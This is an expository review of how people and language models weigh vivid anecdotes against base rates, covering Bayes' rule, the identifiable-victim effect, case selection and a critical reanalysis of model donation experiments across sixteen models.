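# Vivid Anecdotes and Base Rates in Language Models' Reasoning about Policy

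## Stories, statistics and what is known about people

People judging a public policy usually have two kinds of evidence, accounts of particular cases and figures about how often things happen. A vivid anecdote is a concrete, emotionally striking account of one case, used to support a general conclusion. A base rate is how common something is in the relevant population, before considering the details of a particular case. Psychologists have studied how people combine the two for half a century. More recently, researchers have asked the same questions of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next.

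Stories and statistics can support different conclusions about pretrial release. Courts in many countries let some defendants go home until their trial. Suppose that one of them commits a murder while free, that newspapers print the victim's name and photograph, and that a legislator proposes to hold many more defendants in jail. Suppose too that only one in a thousand released defendants commits serious violence (an invented figure). Anyone judging the policy has to count the murder against it, but the proposal would also jail a great many people who would have harmed no one.

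Someone who asks an assistant whether the legislator is right may well be asking in the week of the murder and may include the story in the question. One model answers many such people, so if it gives the story too much weight, it repeats that error across conversations, whereas the errors of separate human advisers at least partly cancel out.

### Three errors that look alike

"Swayed by the story" can mean several things, and an experiment on one of them is weak evidence about the rest.

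Base-rate neglect is an error of belief in which someone gives the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires. For example, a judge might notice that a defendant resembles the murderer in the news and so put the chance of violence at one in three, when the figures support something closer to one in a hundred. Better use of the statistics would correct this error.

The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to give more help to one described person than to people in equal need who are presented as a number. For example, a state might set up a generous fund for a family in the news and give nothing to the families of people whose killings the newspapers did not cover. Its officials could do this even if they estimated every frequency correctly. The objection is that they gave money based on description instead of need, and statistics about released defendants are irrelevant to that.

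A framing effect is a change of choice or advice when the same facts are worded differently. "Of 1,000 released defendants, 999 commit no serious violence" and "one in 1,000 commits serious violence" state the same fact. An adviser who favours release after reading one sentence and detention after reading the other has responded only to the wording. The usual test is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem of 1981, in which an outbreak threatens 600 lives and the reader chooses between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of answers from 2,058 Americans to some 500 questions, includes this problem. Participants marked their preference from 1 (strongly for the certain programme) to 6 (strongly for the gamble). The average was 2.85 when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 3.84 when they were described as deaths.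 This shift did not require a false belief about the disease or sympathy for any particular patient.

### Bayes' rule and the weight on the base rate

Only base-rate neglect has a formula to measure it against. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For the released defendants, the prior odds of serious violence are 1 to 999. If some feature of a case, such as an earlier threat, is ten times as common among those who go on to serious violence as among those who do not, multiplying the prior odds by ten gives 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. The feature is strong evidence, but violence remains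 very unlikely because the starting odds were so low.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each term can then carry a weight of its own:

log posterior odds = *a* × log prior odds + *b* × log likelihood ratio

With both weights at 1, this is Bayes' rule. A value of *a* below 1 is base-rate neglect, and *a* = 0 means that the base rate has no influence. A value of *b* above 1 means that evidence about the particular case counts too much. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, traces the form with two free weights to Grether (1980) and observes that most writing on the subject keeps only the weight on the prior. This simplification hides an ambiguity, because an estimate of 30% for the defendant's chance of violence could come from a small *a* or a large *b*. To isolate *a*, an experimenter has to change only the base rate.

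In Kahneman and Tversky's lawyer-engineer problem (1973), participants read a short personality sketch of one man, supposedly picked at random from 100 sketches of engineers and lawyers. The best-known sketch describes Jack, who is 45, married with four children, conservative and careful. He takes no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. One group is told that 30 of the 100 men are engineers, and another group that 70 are. Both groups estimate the probability that Jack is an engineer.

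The design works even though there is no agreed likelihood ratio for a fondness for sailing and puzzles. Both groups read the same sketch, so the ratio cancels, whatever its value, when one group's odds are divided by the other's. This leaves only the change in the prior odds, from 30/70 to 70/30, which is a factor of 5.44. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives this derivation and recounts the original finding that the two groups gave essentially the same probabilities. That finding puts *a* close to zero in the weighted formula.

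The newer data are less extreme. Toubia and colleagues gave Jack's description to their American sample and got an average answer of 52.17% with 30 engineers and 68.01% with 70. The odds rose from about 1.09 to 2.13, a factor of 1.95, where Bayes' rule requires 5.44. Dividing the logarithm of 1.95 by the logarithm of 5.44 gives *a* ≈ 0.39. When the same people answered again some weeks later, the averages were 52.39% and 70.71%, which gives about 0.46. Of eleven classic experiments comparing separate groups, the lawyer-engineer experiment was the only one whose result the human data failed to reproduce, because people did use the base rate, though they gave it less than half the weight Bayes' rule requires.

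The same averages imply that the sketch multiplied the odds of "engineer" by roughly 1.5. A person who read the sketch that way and gave the base rate its full weight would have answered about 39% in one condition and 78% in the other. The actual averages were 52% and 68%, and this narrower gap shows neglect of the base rate.

These estimates use group averages rather than individual answers, so an *a* of 0.39 may not describe any one person. An average of 52% could come from people who all answered near 52%, or from an even mix of people who repeated the base rate of 30% and people who went by the sketch and answered 75%.

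A weight of that size distorts estimates modestly when the base rate is 30% or 70%, but it could distort them far more when the event is rare. In the example of the defendant who had made a threat, setting *a* = 0.39 and *b* = 1 raises the answer from 1% to about 40%. The lawyer-engineer data cannot show whether people keep the same weight at such low base rates. Shavit notes that Koehler (1996) disputed the claim that base-rate neglect is universal, and that Stengård and colleagues (2022) tested for it over a much wider range of problems than the low-base-rate cases that demonstrations usually rely on. The next section discusses how strong the evidence from a news story is, given that an editor picked it for being shocking. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) gave models Jack's description with 30 engineers in the hundred, and the section on base rates covers their answers.

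### Described victims and numbers of victims

Research on the identifiable-victim effect goes back to a 1968 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling, which contrasted the anxiety and guilt people feel over a particular person's death with their indifference to a statistical one. The standard illustration is Jessica McClure, a small child who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. According to *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003), the public sent her family more than $700,000, which could have saved hundreds of children if it had been spent on preventive health care.

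Her case differs from a statistic in several ways, any of which might explain the donations. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) separated four in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*. An identified victim is more vivid, and her plight is certain rather than probable. People judge her case after the event, when blame is easier to assign. She is also the whole group at risk, so helping her solves the entire problem, whereas the same gift to famine relief addresses only a tiny fraction of it. Their two studies strongly supported only the last explanation, which does not depend on names or photographs.

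To test whether identity matters by itself, Small and Loewenstein removed all personal details. In their laboratory game, every student received $10 in tokens, half then lost it by drawing a card, and those who had kept theirs could share it with one of the losers. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others just after. Those who had already drawn it gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for the others, although they learned nothing about the person from the number. In a field study around Pittsburgh, people had $5 from which they could donate towards a house for a needy family. They gave $2.93 if the letter said the family had already been selected and $2.33 if it said the charity had yet to choose one, though neither letter identified the family.

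Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The laboratory result is about 0.6 and the field result is about 0.26.

The most influential demonstration is *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). Experimenters approached people on a Pennsylvania campus, paid them $5 in one-dollar bills for an unrelated survey, and handed them a letter from the charity Save the Children. One version showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave figures on food shortages in Africa, including three million children affected in Malawi and eleven million people in need of food in Ethiopia. People who read about Rokia donated $2.83 on average, while those who read the figures donated $1.17, a large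 difference by the usual convention.

Small and colleagues argue that there is no correct amount to give to a stranger, so the bias lies only in the inconsistency between the $2.83 and the $1.17. A person can therefore become consistent by giving Rokia less without giving the others more, and that is what happened. Some participants first read a short lesson about the tendency to favour specific people over statistics. Their gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts to the statistical victims hardly changed, at $1.26. In another of the experiments, Rokia's story alone brought in $2.38, the figures alone $1.14, and the two together only $1.43. Participants who had just done arithmetic also gave Rokia less than those who had just described their feelings, but the warm-up task made no difference to gifts for the statistical victims. Small and colleagues add that appeals built on one child may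 raise money that would otherwise not have been given.

*The "Identified Victim" Effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) varied both the identifying details and the number of sick children, one or eight, and concluded that identifying details increase help largely when there is a single victim. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, examined the number of victims alone and similarly found that larger groups tended to draw less help.

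Later and larger studies have found much weaker support for the effect of identification. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) review this evidence in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 results and found an average correlation of .05 between identification and help, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.10. The *d* was about 0.20 for a single identified victim, and slightly negative but not clearly different from zero for identified groups. Even these estimates may be too high. The three largest studies in the pool, one of them with 12,802 participants, showed almost no effect. When Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed the same studies and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, the correlation fell to .002.

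Maier, Wong and Feldman also repeated the Rokia comparison and found no effect. The kind of victim accounted for 0.0% of the variation in their results, and the upper limit of the 95% interval was 0.3%. FORRT's page on *Sympathy and callousness*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only recorded attempt and as a failed replication.

Majumder and colleagues repeated an experiment by Kogut and Ritov that had used little more than a hundred Israeli students. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and analysed 1,835 of them. Each participant read about one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and photographs, and stated how much of an imagined $5 to donate towards a life-saving drug. Neither identification nor number made a detectable difference, and nor did the combination of the two. Majumder and colleagues point out that it is odd for participants to offer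 no more for eight dying children than for one. Participants did offer less to children presented as Russian than to those presented as American (*d* = 0.24). Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that the money was hypothetical and that the $5 limit may have hidden some variation, since 36% of participants in one condition offered all of it. Still, with so many participants, the study should have detected an effect far smaller than the original one.

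Identifying a victim may raise sympathy more reliably than it raises donations. In a series of experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a picture or description of a child increased readers' reported emotion but not their willingness to donate. In one of the experiments, a personal letter from bereaved parents did worse than a plain description of a hospital's work.

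Across these studies, people give on average little or no more to a named victim than to a statistic. The real-cash experiments of 2003 and 2007 may have caught conditions in which the effect is larger, but they were modest in size, and better-powered work has not confirmed their results. A language model that gives much more to the named victim is therefore not simply behaving as people do. Its behavior may be closer to the textbook account of people than to how people behaved in recent studies.

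### The kinds of model

Later comparisons depend on how developers trained each model. A pretrained-only model has learned only to predict text, so it continues a passage without any particular tendency to be useful. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests and be helpful, often on human judgements of which of two answers is better. A reasoning model has learned to work through a problem at length before it answers. Chain-of-thought prompting, which is a technique rather than a kind of model, means telling the model to write out its steps before it answers.

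If an instruction-tuned model favours named victims more than the pretrained model it was built from, some of that preference comes from the further training rather than from the text both models learned from. Reasoning models and chain-of-thought prompting can be compared with the participants who did arithmetic before they read about Rokia, but written steps may not affect a model the way deliberation affected those participants.

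## How much a single case should count

Saying that someone gives a story too much weight assumes that there is a correct weight. A listener can use Bayes' rule to find it, but only if they know the likelihood ratio. For a news story, that ratio depends heavily on case selection, which is how the story came to be told.

### Case selection

Suppose that a release programme covers 10,000 people. If the programme is safe, 1 in 1,000 of them commits a serious violent crime. If it is dangerous, 5 in 1,000 do. Before hearing of any case, an analyst puts the chance that the programme is dangerous at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. (All these figures are invented.)

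The analyst picks one person at random from the files and finds that he has committed such a crime. This result is five times as likely if the programme is dangerous as if it is safe, so the likelihood ratio is 5. The odds become 5 to 4, and the chance that the programme is dangerous rises to about 56%.

Now suppose a journalist goes through all 10,000 files looking for the worst outcome and publishes the same man's crime. A safe programme would produce about 10 such crimes and a dangerous one about 50, so the journalist was almost certain to find one either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the chance that the programme is dangerous stays at 20%.

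Many real searches fall between these two. If a fraction *p* of people offend, a search of *n* people finds at least one offender with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A random draw is a search of one person. The table shows what the analyst should believe after learning that a search of a given size found a case.

| People searched | Chance of finding a case if safe | Chance of finding a case if dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Resulting chance of danger |
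|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.0 | 56% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39.4% | 4.1 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.3% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 | 20% |

A murder is therefore real evidence against a small pilot scheme but almost none against a large national programme. The calculation assumes the analyst learns only that at least one case exists. A count would be far more useful. If the journalist reported that the full search had found 12 offenders, the analyst could be practically certain the programme was safe, because a dangerous one would almost never produce so few.

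The same difficulty appears in a well-known puzzle. Mr Smith has two children, and at least one is a boy. How likely is it that both are? The usual answer is one third, since two boys is one of three equally likely combinations that include a boy. That is correct if somebody asked Mr Smith whether he had a son and he said yes. If somebody instead met one of the children by chance and it was a boy, the answer is one half, because the child met is twice as likely to be a boy in a family with two sons as in a family with one. *Variations on the two-child problem* (2023) points out that the standard answers depend on an unstated assumption about how the information was obtained. *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities* (1982) had already made the general point that a model of such a problem must represent how the information was obtained as well as the information itself.

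How a case was selected also affects whether a base rate is relevant. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, give the example of guessing the profession of a 50-year-old man at a dean's birthday party. National figures on male employment are a poor starting point, because the dean did not invite guests at random. Similarly, in the lawyer-engineer problem, the proportion of engineers (30 in 100) is relevant only if someone really picked the sketch at random. Experimenters had told participants the choice was random, but had written the sketches to fit a stereotype or to be uninformative.

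Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore let some of their 97 students do the drawing. Each of these students watched the experimenter fold ten sheets, marked on the back as engineers or lawyers, and drop them into an urn. The student then drew one. On an index from 0 (base rate ignored) to 1 (Bayes' rule followed), these students scored 0.63, compared with 0.35 for students who had only read that the sampling was random. Every sheet in an urn carried the same sketch, so the draw did not affect which sketch a student read, but the students did not know that. Some of the base-rate neglect in the previous section may reflect doubts about the sampling, or inattention to it, more than an inability to combine two numbers.

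### When one story should change a judgment

If two competing hypotheses both predict that a certain kind of case exists, finding one by searching for it doesn't help decide between them. If one hypothesis predicts that no such case exists, a single case can be decisive, no matter how it was found.

The simplest use of a single case is as a counterexample. If an official claims that nobody on the release programme has ever committed a serious violent crime, one verified case refutes the claim, but it does not help the analyst decide whether the rate is 1 or 5 in 1,000.

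A few cases can also be the first sign of a rare harm. *Insights Into Immunothrombotic Mechanisms in Acute Stroke* recounts that trials with more than 11,000 participants had shown a favourable safety profile for ChAdOx1, AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. In 2021 doctors described five people who had developed both blood clots and low platelet counts 7 to 10 days after a first dose. According to *To what extent AstraZeneca ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine is safe and effective?*, a review that summarises their report, the five were among more than 130,000 vaccinated people, and the doctors proposed that the vaccine had caused a rare clotting disorder.

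Doctors noticed these cases because they were alarming, so the cases were not a random sample. But the combination of symptoms is so unusual that very few such cases, if any, would have followed a harmless vaccine in a population of that size. The trials did not contradict the reports either. Five in 130,000 is one in 26,000, so 11,000 participants would have had fewer than half a case on average, even if all of them had received the vaccine.

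The same five cases could easily mislead a person deciding whether to be vaccinated, because they show both that the harm exists and that it is very rare. *Vaccine-Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia (VITT)*, a later review, notes that such events can disproportionately affect public confidence and policy.

A case can also reveal a mechanism. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that some well-documented reports prove that a drug caused an injury, with no need for a formal study to confirm it. They describe four kinds:

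- Doctors find the drug itself in the damaged tissue, as when a kidney stone consists almost entirely of it.
- The injury has a location or pattern that points to the drug, such as mouth ulcers where a patient applied aspirin.
- A physical test reproduces the reaction, for instance by exposing treated skin to ultraviolet light.
- The patient has an infection, and the organism matches one in the product.

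A kidney stone with only a trace of the drug does not qualify as a definitive case, because the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there. Even a definitive case does not show how often the harm occurs, and Aronson and Hauben say researchers would still need independent data to quantify the risk.

Stories about policy can also reveal mechanisms. An inquiry might find that a murderer was free because the court's computer did not display a warrant from a neighbouring county. The programme's crime figures would not have measured that fault, which probably affects other defendants. The story would be a good reason to repair the computer system and count the other missing warrants, but a weak reason to jail more defendants in general.

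Drug regulators have long acted on single cases. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that case reports were the evidence behind 71% of withdrawals. The share fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, though the later group has only 26 products. These figures show how often regulators relied on case reports, not how often they were right to. Of the 462 products, 179 were withdrawn in only one country, and Onakpoya and colleagues describe the pattern across countries as inconsistent.

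### When the base rate is the weaker evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that the base rates are correct. In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) objected that real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. He argued that psychologists had oversold the base-rate fallacy, because people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when they are reliable or learned from experience. He also objected to applying Bayes' theorem mechanically and calling every departure an error, without checking the theorem's assumptions or asking what the person was trying to achieve. Two of the problems with real base rates allow a single case to change a judgment more.

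A base rate can mislead when its reference class fits the case badly. In his reply to Koehler, *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, Gigerenzer recalls driving to an HIV test that he needed for an American green card. About 0.02% of German men had the virus. The test detected 99% of infections and gave a false positive for 0.5% of uninfected people. Of 10,000 men, two would have the virus and test positive, and about 50 others would also test positive. The chance of infection after a positive result would therefore be about 4%. But Gigerenzer belonged to several groups with different infection rates, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which rate to use. In a group where 1% had the virus (an invented figure), a positive result would mean a chance of about 67%.

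A defendant with three convictions for violence likewise belongs to a group with a higher rate than defendants in general, so a story that mentions the convictions should change the estimate for him. But narrowing the group makes the rate less precise, because it is based on fewer people. Another reply, *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), criticises Koehler for paying too little attention to how precision and the choice of reference class interact. It also distinguishes between being permitted to adopt a base rate as one's own probability and being required to do so.

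The other problem is that official figures can omit the people affected. Onakpoya and colleagues cite evidence that doctors seldom report adverse drug reactions, so a low official count may reflect underreporting more than safety. A release programme that counts only convictions would similarly miss every crime that its victims never reported. One victim's account, if verified, shows that the figures are incomplete. To measure the gap, an analyst could take a sample of victims from another source, such as hospital records, and check how many appear in the official data.

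Other replies to Koehler disagreed about how much of the Bayesian standard still holds. *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996) suggests that information outside the laboratory may not divide cleanly into base rates and facts about the individual, in which case the base-rate fallacy may not be defined there. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) finds Koehler's critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defends both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. Koehler kept to his position, arguing in *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research* (1997) that researchers should stop taking Bayesian use of base rates as their starting hypothesis.

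Later evidence supports Koehler on how much the task matters. In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023) gave people the same problem in two forms, with a base rate of 25%, evidence that was 80% accurate, and a correct answer of 57%. Many people answered 25% when the problem concerned coloured balls from urns. Answers of about 80% were far more common when it concerned a witness to a taxi accident. Both groups had every number they needed to apply Bayes' rule, so either answer was still a mistake.

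The right weight for a case is therefore well defined when the experimenter states the rates, the reference class and how the case was chosen. An experiment that pairs a news story with a national statistic without stating these has no single correct answer, so a model that shifts its answer towards the story has not necessarily made an error.

### What a speaker's choice implies

Listeners also learn something from a speaker's choice to tell a story, because people in ordinary conversation expect one another to be truthful, informative and relevant. If a friend who knows a neighbourhood mentions a burglary to someone about to rent there, the friend probably thinks burglary is a problem in the area. It would be odd for the listener to treat the burglary as only one incident out of thousands.

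Schwarz, Strack and colleagues tested whether this expectation contributes to base-rate neglect in *Base Rates, Representativeness, and the Logic of Conversation* (1991). They gave 44 German students a description that was useless for the judgment they had to make. The students relied on it more when it was presented as a psychologist's written statement than when it was presented as a random sample drawn by a computer. A psychologist presumably has a reason for writing something down, so it was sensible for the students to infer that the description was relevant, even though it wasn't.

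How much to infer from an anecdote depends on what the speaker wants. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models a sender who has many true reports about the state of the world and can pass on only one. Sender and receiver both want the receiver's action to fit the facts, but their ideal actions differ by an amount known to both. Even a small difference leads a sender with many reports to choose an extreme one, although she very probably has another that would reveal the truth almost exactly. A Bayesian receiver expects this and corrects for it, so on average the sender doesn't persuade the receiver to move closer to her ideal action. The receiver is still worse off, because extreme reports are a less precise guide to the truth. If the sender can commit in advance to a rule for choosing, as a newspaper with a reputation to protect might, she generally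 sends the most representative report.

A motivated speaker's weak story can count against the speaker's side. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks averaged more or less than five inches. A contestant with a known stake in the verdict could reveal one stick. Two thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When a contestant revealed a stick that only weakly favoured his side, these participants' belief in that side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the others stayed at 50.1. By the same reasoning, if an opponent of the release programme searches all 10,000 files and the worst case he can find is shoplifting, that is good evidence that the programme is safe.

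A user who mentions a murder when asking an assistant about bail shows that the case matters to them, and a helpful answer will address it. But the assistant can learn very little from the mention about how often released defendants kill.

### Two requirements

Vividness alone should not change a belief. If two accounts report the same facts and came to light in the same way, they should lead to the same probability, even if one includes a photograph and a grieving mother and the other is a line in a spreadsheet. Some vivid details are evidence, because a name and a date let a reader check the story and a description of an injury may point to its cause. A fair comparison, as described in the section on testing resistance, has to keep such information constant. The principle that vividness alone should not matter applies only to belief, and leaves open whether a government owes something special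 to a person it can identify.

Diagnostic content should change a belief roughly as much as the likelihood ratio warrants. An adviser who learns that the offender came from a random audit should raise their estimate from 20% to about 56%, then return to 20% if it turns out that there was no audit and a journalist had searched every file. An adviser who ignored all stories would never be swayed by a photograph, but would also have dismissed the five clotting cases because the trials had looked reassuring.

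## Named victims and numbers of victims

Experiments on the identifiable-victim effect measure what a model gives rather than what it believes. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) ran ten such experiments on 16 models from nine organisations and collected 51,955 usable answers. Most of the designs come from Small and colleagues and from Kogut and Ritov, which allows some comparison with people.

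### One trial

In the basic experiment, the model reads that it has just earned $5 for completing a survey and may donate any part of it to Save the Children. In some trials it then reads about a child, such as Rokia, and in others it reads a list of figures on food shortages in Africa. Raiyan adapted both texts from Small and colleagues.

The model then chooses how much to donate, in whole dollars from 0 to 5. It also rates, from 1 to 5, how upsetting the situation is, how sympathetic and how touched it felt, how much moral responsibility it has to help, and how appropriate a gift would be. The reply follows a fixed format, with the donation on the first line, then the ratings, then a short explanation.

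Raiyan used five different children and five versions of the figures. Depending on the trial, Raiyan asked the model what it would give, what a typical person should give, or what it would advise a person to give. Some prompts also assigned the model a role, either a participant in a study or an adviser on charity.

Raiyan ran each text on each model three times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 0.7. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. At 0 the model nearly always produces its most likely answer, while at 0.7 its answers can vary.

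### Opposite results behind one average

Raiyan reports that models gave an average of $4.06 to a named child and $3.79 in response to the figures (*d* = 0.223), but that behavior varied widely between models.

| Model | Gift to named child | Gift in response to figures | Difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | +$1.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | +$1.60 | 1.55 |
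| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | +$0.99 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | +$0.87 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | $4.29 | $3.40 | +$0.89 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | +$0.71 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | +$0.86 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | +$0.40 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | +$0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0.00 |
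| LLaMA 3 8B Instruct | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | −$0.15 | −0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Base | $1.40 | $3.00 | −$1.60 | −0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

Nine models gave more to the named child. The difference was statistically significant for eight of them and marginal for Granite. Two models gave $5 every time, so the $5 limit may have hidden a preference. The other five gave more in response to the figures, but the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2. LLaMA 3 8B Base, a pretrained-only model, often didn't follow the required format, so its apparent reversal is based on few readable answers.

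The *d* values make some of these differences look bigger than they are, because a model's answers often hardly vary. Claude Opus 4.6 has a *d* of −0.30 for a difference of five cents. Its published averages and effect sizes imply that it gave $2 to a named child in three trials out of 130 and $3 in all the rest. At the other end of the range, GPT-OSS-120B's two averages differ by $1.60, slightly less than the $1.66 that Small and colleagues found among people in 2007.

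The number of trials also overstates how much evidence there is about each model. Thirteen models gave 50 answers to each kind of description at temperature 0.7. An average of 50 whole-dollar answers can be any multiple of two cents, but all of these averages are multiples of twenty cents. This would happen if each model gave the same answer all ten times it read a particular text. Each comparison would then depend on only about five texts of each kind. The significance levels for single models fit a calculation on 130 separate answers, so they would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

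Two of the most striking results change sign with the sampling temperature. At temperature 0, GPT-5.2 gave more to the named child than in response to figures ($4.20 against $3.80), but at 0.7 it gave the child less ($3.00 against $4.00). GPT-OSS-120B gave the child less at 0 ($3.80 against $4.20) and more at 0.7 ($5.00 against $2.80). Kimi K2.5 has the largest *d* in the table, based on 35 trials. At 0.7 it gave every named child $5 and answered every set of figures with $3, but at 0 its averages were $3.67 and $3.50. Any ranking of models by how much they favor named victims therefore depends partly on the sampling settings.

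Even the size of the pooled effect is uncertain. Raiyan says the headline figures come from 3,726 trials, but a breakdown of the same number of trials by temperature gives averages that combine to about $3.55 and $3.38, a difference of 17 cents instead of 27. The statistical test that compares the models could have included only about 1,855 trials, so the headline figures and the table may describe half of the data.

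Raiyan also compares the models with people inconsistently, describing the pooled effect as about twice the human one in the abstract but as close to it in the discussion and conclusion. The inconsistency comes from the choice of human figure. Raiyan takes Lee and Feeley's *d* of 0.10 as their result for single victims, but in Majumder and colleagues' review it is the average for all identified victims. The models' pooled effect of 0.223 is nearly the same as the single-victim figure of 0.20. The models that favour named children do so far more than people did in the later replications. Hardly any models have an effect near 0.223, so comparing that average with a human figure reveals little about any particular model.

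### Whether a difference is an error

As with people, there is no correct amount for a model to give out of $5, so a gap between gifts shows at most that the model is inconsistent, and either amount could be the mistaken one. Giving 68 cents less because a child has a name is as inconsistent as giving 68 cents more. Raiyan calls models such as GPT-5.2 "rationally inverted" and attributes their answers to a utilitarian preference for helping the many. But a utilitarian donor would want to know what the $5 achieves, and neither description gives the cost of helping a child.

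Economists face a similar problem when they ask households what cleaner rivers are worth to them, since no market price exists to check the answers. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) applied the economists' methods to language models. The model advises a household on whether to vote for a policy that would improve water quality and raise the household's taxes. The researchers cannot know what the policy is worth, but they can check whether support falls as the tax rises and whether a larger improvement is valued at least as much as a smaller one. A model that passes these checks has answered coherently but may still be wrong. Alexander and Kling also argue that an adviser should be held to a higher standard, because a person who values a larger improvement less than a smaller one may have limited attention, whereas an adviser who recommends doing so has made a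 mistake.

By that reasoning, the trials in which a model advises someone else are the most relevant to assistants, but they are few because only the basic experiment included them. In the other nine experiments, the prompt told the model that it was a participant in a study and should answer "as a person would". A model that follows this instruction may be portraying a sympathetic human donor, so its answer might not match what it would recommend to a charity.

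Models also don't pay for the donations they make. Raiyan acknowledges this and adds that the donations may reflect conventions about generosity, or the wording of the prompt, more than a stable preference. Alexander and Kling's results show that the form of the question can matter a lot. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, recommended a yes vote in all 600 trials of the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years on a household income of $75,000. When the researchers asked for the highest tax worth paying, with an income of $100,000, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, which always gave the full $5, might distinguish between recipients if they had $500 to divide.

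### What else differs between the descriptions

A fair test would change only whether the reader can identify the victim, but the texts about Rokia and about the food crisis differ in several other ways. The text about Rokia includes a promise that her life "will be changed for the better" and that the charity will work with her family to provide food, education and medical care. The text about the food crisis gives figures on the disaster but no such promise. A donor who cares only about results could therefore reasonably give more to Rokia.

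Raiyan's experiment on identifying details suggests that the name itself does little. It has six levels, and each adds something to the one before:

1. a person in need
2. a 7-year-old child
3. a 7-year-old girl
4. Rokia, a 7-year-old girl
5. Rokia, a 7-year-old girl from Bamako, Mali
6. a full account of her life and illness

Adding the girl's age raised the average gift by 38 cents, the largest increase at any step. Adding her sex, name and city then lowered it to $3.27, and the full account raised it to $3.62. Raiyan proposes that a list of attributes makes the girl look more like a data point than a person. That is possible, but the two increases have simpler explanations. The first may have occurred because the age showed that the person was a young child, although an appendix gives the barest version as "a child", in which case the only new information was the age. The full account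 adds that Rokia weighs 28 pounds, which is evidence of how ill she is as well as a vivid detail.

A third experiment varied how far away the victims lived. The named children were Emily in Appalachia, Katya in Moldova and Rokia in Mali, each with a matching set of regional figures. Emily received $4.08 on average and Rokia $3.80, a *d* of 0.30. The amounts given in response to the figures barely changed with distance, from $2.88 for Appalachia to $2.80 for Mali and its neighbours. The preference for the nearer child resembles the one for American over Russian children in Majumder and colleagues' study. The experiment may underestimate this preference, because Rokia weighs 28 pounds and Emily 35, so Rokia seems to be in worse health. But a single model, GPT-OSS-20B, accounts for much of this preference. It gave $4.53 to the near child and $2.76 to the far one, while several others gave $5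 to everybody.

The difference between named children and figures was far larger in this experiment than in the basic one, although the models were the same. Its *d* was 1.26 for Appalachia, 1.14 for Moldova and 0.99 for Mali, compared with 0.223 before. The wording is a likely reason. The prompt is an invitation to help pay for "the medical treatment described below". Emily's story mentions a county hospital and a treatment her family cannot afford, but the regional figures show only how many children are poor or ill, so the model has no specific treatment to pay for. Since the effect changed fivefold between sets of texts, it has no single size that would apply to a real grant application.

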